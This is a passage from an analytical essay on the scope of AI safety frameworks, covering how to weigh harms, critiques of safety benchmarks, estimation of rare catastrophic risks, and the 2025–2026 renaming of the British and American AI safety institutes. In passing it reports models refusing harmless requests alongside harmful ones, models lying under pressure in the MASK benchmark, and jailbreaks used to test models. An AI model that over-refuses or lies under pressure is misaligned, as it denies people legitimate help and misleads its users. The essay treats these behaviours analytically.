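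A developer could instead give strict priority to irreversible harm, dealing with deaths and permanent injuries before anything else. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended a similar idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, equipment in a television station has fallen on a worker, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. By the same reasoning, no number of crude jokes could outweigh the crushed hand in the warehouse.

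Scanlon's worker is certainly in pain, whereas a safety framework mostly deals with chances of harm, and people accept small chances of death for minor benefits, as when they drive to the cinema. A developer that gave irreversible harm strict priority could never turn to anything else, because even if the chance of the epidemic fell to one in a trillion, reducing it further would still come before preventing 52 million insults. The developer could stop at some acceptable chance, but then it would need a threshold again. Irreversible harm is also not always enormous. Losing a hand is irreversible too, so the rule doesn't help the developer choose between the robot and the epidemic.

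A company can also give different harms to different teams, each with its own document, budget and tests. OpenAI works roughly this way, with the Preparedness Framework for severe harm and other policies for the rest. Pathogen specialists can then work without debating how to handle slurs. But someone still has to set the budgets, and an executive who gives $50 million to the pathogen team and $5 million to the team for abusive answers has compared the two harms without writing down how. The teams' remedies also interfere with one another. A stricter filter on biology questions may turn away a nurse who needs an answer, and the team that installed the filter has little reason to count that as a failure.

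Under all three schemes, somebody still has to compare the harms, whether a regulator, an engineer or a finance department. Separate thresholds seem best if the company has to publish them, because outsiders can then see what it has accepted and object.

### What the benchmarks count

Any of these schemes needs measurements, and developers get many of theirs from benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (January 2026). They searched a preprint library and the main conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics for papers that mentioned "benchmark" together with a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They used Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition to decide what counted. They found no new patterns after classifying 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. The sample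 is large but not random, so its percentages may not hold for all safety benchmarks.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81 per cent) test only known risks with prompts fixed in advance, such as a standard list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new variants of known failures. Five cover problems that researchers had studied elsewhere but rarely treated as safety issues, and only two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

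Few benchmarks measure how severe a harm is. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79 per cent) rely wholly or mainly on pass or fail, so a mild insult and a usable recipe for poison can each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those have a principled basis for their levels. The bases Yu and colleagues accepted include earlier research, industry standards and the usage policies of AI companies. Khlaaf's argument implies that a usage policy is a weak basis for a severity scale, because it records what a company wants.

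Even a graded score may not be proportional to harm. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, we can't conclude that its users suffer half as much, because nobody has checked how much harm a point on the scale corresponds to outside the test.

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues show how much real-world data can change the meaning of a score. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o refused about half of the forbidden requests for sexual content and about half of those for violent or extremist content, so the two problems looked equally large. But in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, sexual requests made up 5.9 per cent of the total and violent or extremist ones 0.8 per cent. Multiplying each share by the failure rate gives an expected 3 per cent of queries that end in forbidden sexual content, compared with 0.4 per cent for violence and extremism and 0.009 per cent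 for self-harm.

Sexual content is more than 300 times as common as content about self-harm, but few people would rank harms by frequency alone. An erotic story that an adult asked for may hurt nobody, whereas a single answer about self-harm could contribute to a death.

The appendix then converts a score into money, using copyright as the example. It starts from a benchmark in which jailbreaks got a version of GPT-4 to reproduce protected material about 0.6 per cent of the time. About 1 per cent of real queries contain a jailbreak, and about two takedown notices in a thousand lead to a lawsuit. The imaginary service has 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries, or 3.65 million queries a year, and a typical American court award is about $31,600. These figures, multiplied together and rounded to powers of ten, give an expected loss of about $10,000 a year.

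Yu and colleagues offer this to illustrate the method, not as a forecast. The expected loss is very sensitive to severity. It is about $100 a year with a low award of $345 and about $1 million with a high one of $2.9 million. The calculation also measures what the company may have to pay rather than what authors lose, so the expected loss would be zero if nobody sued, however many books the model copied.

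Copyright is also an unusually easy case because courts have already awarded damages for copying. The song lyrics that OpenAI forbids its models to reproduce are among the few items in its rules whose harm could be estimated in dollars today. Courts don't award damages for most insults, so anyone who repeated the exercise for the crude joke would have to invent the last number.

### Safety scores that follow capability

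A safety benchmark can also measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the models' results. They then checked whether the more capable models also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to look less safe.

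| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people have used | −31% |
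| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It does not fall back on stereotypes | −37% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked capability. A company can raise its score on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

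The table also shows why averaging scores can mislead. Suppose a company reports the mean of TruthfulQA and the WMDP biology test as its safety score. A more capable model will probably rate as safer on TruthfulQA and less safe on WMDP, so the mean might barely change even though the model knows much more about pathogens.

A safety improvement can still be valuable when it correlates highly with general capability. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong drug doses, fewer patients come to harm, and an engineer would record that reduction whatever its cause. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems should cause fewer random accidents. They mainly object to how credit and research money are distributed, and think both should go to problems that bigger models won't solve on their own.

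They studied models from 2024 and earlier, but newer tests support the same conclusion. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 in their main analysis. Benchmarks meant to test the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Some, including tests of ethics and bias, agreed more closely with tests of capability than with one another. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

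One of their examples, the bias test BBQ, bears on the hiring model. A model might be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new commercial model. An employer who relied on it would learn little about how the model treats real applicants.

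Safety benchmarks do not all measure a single quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports results for 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying ability explained 47 per cent of the variation, while the best account used three abilities, which together explained 77 per cent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a change that raises one safety score can lower another.

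Agents raise the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three tests of agent safety. Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. But on R-Judge, which asks a model to judge records of what other agents did, it came last at recognising the harmless ones. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model like this one may score well partly because it is incompetent. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on R-Judge's headline measure, ahead of five of the 21 models with valid results.

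Better tests are possible. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) was designed to separate honesty from accuracy by putting models under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *HEARSAYBENCH* (October 2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, reported a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was slightly lower.

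*HEARSAYBENCH* also scores physical and social harm separately, and the models did worse on social harm in all but one group of scenarios. These scores help show where models are weak, but they don't show that social harm is the greater danger because, as in Saeri and colleagues' survey, equal scores don't necessarily mean equal damage.

### Harms too spread out to test and too rare to count

Some harms appear only when many decisions are considered together. Suppose ten employers each use a different program to sort applications, and each program wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten employers use the same model and it gives the same result for her application each time, the chance is 1 in 5. A benchmark would still give the shared model the same score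 as the ten separate programs, because the error rate for each decision is 20 per cent in both cases.

Most benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring this kind of harm. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 (68 per cent) rely on single question-and-answer exchanges. Testing longer conversations would help detect harm like the teenager's, which developed over several weeks of chatbot use, but it would not reveal the shared rejections or the weakening of an election. To detect those, an auditor would need data from many users or employers, and ideally a comparison with a similar place where people did not use the model.

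Such harms are also hard to catch early. Einarsson and colleagues point out that these harms start small and become obvious only once a system has reached a great many people, often because it is working as its makers intended. By then the people who might have served as a comparison are using it too. Discrimination and other harms to human rights are also hard to estimate clearly, even on rough, qualitative scales, according to Ziosi and colleagues. An auditor can count the applicants whom a model wrongly rejected, but the count does not measure how bad it is to be rejected for one's race.

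The epidemic's severity is comparatively clear, but its frequency is unknown. The absence of such disasters so far proves very little about how likely they are. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in a given number of years, its yearly chance could still be as high as three divided by that number. Ten years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a yearly chance of more than one in four. Showing from experience alone that the chance was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a disaster while the same models were in use, but developers replace their models every few months.

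Nuclear accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate risk from past accidents alone, so they combine the failure rates of individual parts. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar method for AI, which breaks an attack into steps, estimates how much an AI model would help with each, and combines the estimates. Other researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. Where there are no records, the estimates have to come from experts, and nobody knows how reliable experts are on this subject.

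Errors in such a chain multiply. Suppose the estimate of 100 expected deaths a year from the hypothetical epidemic is the product of five estimates, such as how many groups want to cause one and how often a model supplies the step they lack. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of up to 243. The expected deaths could then be anything from fewer than one to about 24,000 a year, a far wider range than the thousandfold uncertainty about how much weight to give an insult.

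## Whether a wide scope takes attention from the worst risks

The estimates are too uncertain to calculate how much attention each harm should get. People who want a narrow framework fear that everyday harms would take attention from the epidemic, and that a political quarrel over offensive jokes could end the work on pathogens. Both are predictions about how people and institutions behave, and there is some evidence on each.

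### How the word "safety" spread

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain how the word "safety" came to cover so much. They take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone weaker. It has since spread to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act that nobody intended.

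Fearnley and Habli think the meaning of "safety" has spread beyond its engineering sense in two ways. It has spread sideways to other kinds of harm, including injustice, such as biased hiring, and human extinction. It has also spread downward from severe psychological injury, such as trauma, to anxiety and low mood. Their examples include proposals that safety benchmarks should test for offensive language because it may affect mental wellbeing.

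Extinction and unfair bank loans are both new concerns relative to the engineering sense of "safety". This comparison is only partly convincing, since a machine that killed everyone would obviously damage people's health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human control over the future, which engineers never tried to assess. Their account does weaken appeals to history, both from people who want to reserve the word "safety" for extinction and from Nelson, who says the broad sense came first.

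They attribute the change mainly to the technology. A nuclear plant was largely a closed system that failed in well-understood ways, so a short list of harms was enough, whereas a chatbot will talk to anyone about almost anything. They quote government papers, campaigners and researchers, which shows that people use the word in these wider senses but not how common each sense has become.

Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in broadening the meaning of "safety". An assessor who examines many harms together can notice how they interact, including where reducing one makes another worse. A developer also has to state which harms its safety case covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This second benefit is less certain, because a developer can just as easily leave the word vague. They also describe drawbacks, including a field split into factions and a term that could become "operationally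 meaningless". They decline to say whether the change is good overall. They were less neutral in *Risk of What?*, where they and their colleagues argued for including psychological harm and leaving out systemic harm.

Part of the dispute is about whether a wide scope overloads AI safety, as Tasioulas and Albergotti complained. Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, pointed to the summit declaration's references to human rights and the United Nations' development goals. Albergotti compared the wide scope to requiring the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, to also check that every product was safe and cut carbon emissions. He concluded that no agency or profession could attend to every effect of AI.

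OSHA handles both frequent small accidents and rare disasters, with different rules for each. It deals with falls from ladders, and since 1992 it has also enforced rules to prevent explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants. The comparison with OSHA is a reason to leave hiring models to someone else, but not to drop injuries such as a crushed hand and cover only catastrophes such as an epidemic.

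### Whether one worry drives out another

Some people say that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and others say the reverse. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this demand and disputes it. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that his guess was that people who work on bias had widened the vocabulary to "kill anti-extinction efforts".

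Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the *Nature* version of this claim. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. A control group saw no headlines. Each of the other groups saw five, with short opening texts, about extinction, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

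The table gives the effect of reading about extinction, in points on each scale.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, could be chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |
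| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |

Reading about extinction therefore made people somewhat more worried about extinction, and had no consistent effect on their worry about present harms. Only the drop of 0.42 fits the distraction theory, and it just missed the usual standard of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those could be expected to look significant by chance. The drop also did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, whose results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points out of 10 unlikely. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

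This is good evidence about a single exposure to the news, but it can't show the effect of years of coverage. People using a rating scale can also rate every risk as serious, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose which risks to deal with.

More importantly for a safety framework, the experiments test only whether concern about catastrophic risk reduces concern about immediate harms. People who favour a narrow framework fear the reverse, that concern about bias and rudeness will reduce concern about mass death. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about immediate harms, which could have tested this, but their main text gives no estimate of the effect on worry about extinction.

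Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find nothing in the story that concerns them personally. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for the view that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, the teenager's case may draw people into the debate whom the epidemic alone would not. But greater concern about AI does not necessarily become support for screening laboratory questions, since a parent alarmed by companion chatbots may want only an age limit.

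The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments to support the general rule that one worry about AI doesn't usually distract from another. The rule is plausible for public opinion, since someone who distrusts AI companies for one reason will readily believe another. It is less plausible for budgets, because a pound spent on one test isn't available for another.

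Suppose a testing institute spends its whole budget of £10 million a year on catastrophic risks. A wider remit would cut their share of the budget to 40 per cent, but might win support from parents, trade unions and equality campaigners. Spending on catastrophic risks would rise only if the total budget grew to more than £25 million. Nobody seems to have measured whether a wide remit attracts that much money. The best evidence comes from two government institutes that changed their remits in 2025, although many other things changed at the same time.

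### The British and American institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute with a wide remit after the 2023 summit. Fearnley and Habli point out that the British institute's early description of safety included effects on democracy, biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". The American institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, according to Albergotti.

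On 14 February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

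The change of scope was untidy. The institute stopped working on bias but gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, which are grave crimes but not mass-casualty events. The AI Security Institute has since listed six areas of work, including "societal resilience" (the effects of widespread AI on the economy and society) and "human influence" (which includes manipulation). Someone reading only this list might not guess that the institute had narrowed its remit. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the new emphasis. It took the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI, and warned that the most capable models bring security weaknesses of their own.

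The American institute had a harder time. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the institute's staff were not invited to the summit. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of recent hires. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive.

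The Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025 and changed its purpose. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would test for "demonstrable risks", such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would also defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

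The following month, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. The plan kept the centre's tests for national security risks.

By late 2026 the two institutes were in very different positions. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the British institute and another £165 million for protection against biological threats. The American centre gained testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the administration was also considering at the time whether to review new models before release. The following month, officials told the centre to stop publishing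 its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The centre changed its name again after President Trump directed federal agencies on 29 September to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) describes the change of term as a loyalty test for companies. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the centre had no permanent leader and was still not publishing. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

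### Whether breadth caused the backlash

Some of this looks like what supporters of a narrow definition had predicted. Albergotti warned about "toxic political discourse" in March 2024, almost a year before the first renaming. The venture capitalist Mike Solana told him that the confusion of terms helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff". The British government named only bias and free speech as subjects the institute would not focus on, and Lutnick's complaint about censorship seems to be aimed at the same kind of work.

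President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows how breadth can both help and hurt. Wang attributes its range, from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity and foreign developers, to different communities' ideas of safety. Each community could support an order that included its own concern. But President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, so the biosecurity provisions lost their legal basis along with those on civil rights. If each subject had had its own order, he would have had to decide whether to revoke each one.

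Other evidence suggests that breadth was not the main cause. Axios attributed the new American policy to innovation, national security and competition, and Carvao (2025) interpreted the American renaming as putting speed and competitiveness ahead of long-term risk and public accountability. An administration with those priorities would also have disliked costly tests for pathogen risks. California's SB 1047 dealt mainly with catastrophes, yet much of the technology industry opposed it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it months before the change of president.

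The instruction to NIST suggests that a different label wouldn't have done much to protect work on bias. NIST's guide to generative AI already listed bias under fairness rather than safety, much as people who want separate names recommend, but the administration objected to the subject wherever it appeared.

The later history of the American centre is probably the strongest evidence. By 2026 it had concentrated for a year on the risks that the catastrophe view prioritises, and officials still stopped it from publishing. The British institute had also dropped bias, and it received more money. A narrow remit therefore doesn't guarantee political support, though two institutes are a small sample and the countries differ in many other ways. Breadth seems to have made it easier for opponents to attack the work and to have influenced which subjects were dropped first. The change of government and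 the race with China better explain why American policy changed.

### Ways of dividing the work

A legislature that wants to deal with both the hiring model and the epidemic has to decide who will handle each. One option is to use separate bodies, as the United States does for aircraft, consumer products and workplaces. Each body learns its own industry well. The table shows which federal body would most likely handle each of the five cases today.

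| Case | Federal body | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The joke | None | The constitution protects most speech of this kind from the government |
| The teenager | Federal Trade Commission | Sue a company over unfair or deceptive practices |
| The robot | OSHA | Inspect the warehouse and fine the employer |
| The hiring model | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Investigate complaints and sue private employers |
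| The epidemic | CAISSI | Test models that developers agree to submit |

The weakest body is responsible for the worst of the five harms. ABC News contrasts CAISSI with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that every manufacturer must meet. CAISSI has no such powers over AI models. Leaving the lesser harms to other bodies therefore doesn't ensure that anyone is equipped to deal with a catastrophe.

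Separate bodies also need the same scarce experts. One language model might run a robot, sort applications and answer questions about pathogens, and each regulator would need people who could test it. Dividing CAISSI's $10 million equally among four regulators would leave each with $2.5 million. A shared testing laboratory would avoid the duplication if the regulators could see its results.

Separate rules for different harms do keep political damage to one set from spreading to the others. In April 2025 another executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal results, but it did not change the rules on machinery and aircraft. This separation doesn't help the rejected applicants, because an auditor would detect the hiring model's bias by comparing results.

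One body can also run several frameworks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies general workplace law to ladders and separate regulations to chemical plants that could kill hundreds of people. Under those regulations, the most dangerous sites must submit a detailed safety report. Ladder safety doesn't take up space in that report, and inspectors can still learn from one another. The arrangement would suit robot injuries and epidemics, which need different tests but some of the same knowledge about models. Its weakness is that all the frameworks depend on the same leadership. When the American centre lost two directors in a few months, no other federal body was ready to take over its tests.

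The remaining option is a single tiered framework that lists every harm but attaches heavier duties to the severe ones. No harm is left uncovered between two regulators, and a harm can move up a tier if it turns out to be worse than expected. The danger is that someone will reduce the tiers to one overall result.

The AI Safety Index, a report card on AI companies, covers both kinds of harm in one document and names each separately. Its publisher is the Future of Life Institute, whose director, Aguirre, wanted people to name their concerns precisely. In the July 2025 edition, independent reviewers graded seven companies in six areas, including "current harms" and "existential safety". Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, but no company got higher than a D for existential safety.

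If six such grades counted equally, a company with a B in five areas and an F in existential safety would average between a C+ and a B−. It could raise that average by making its chatbot more polite. The index publishes each grade, so readers can see the F, but a law that set only a minimum average could let the company pass.
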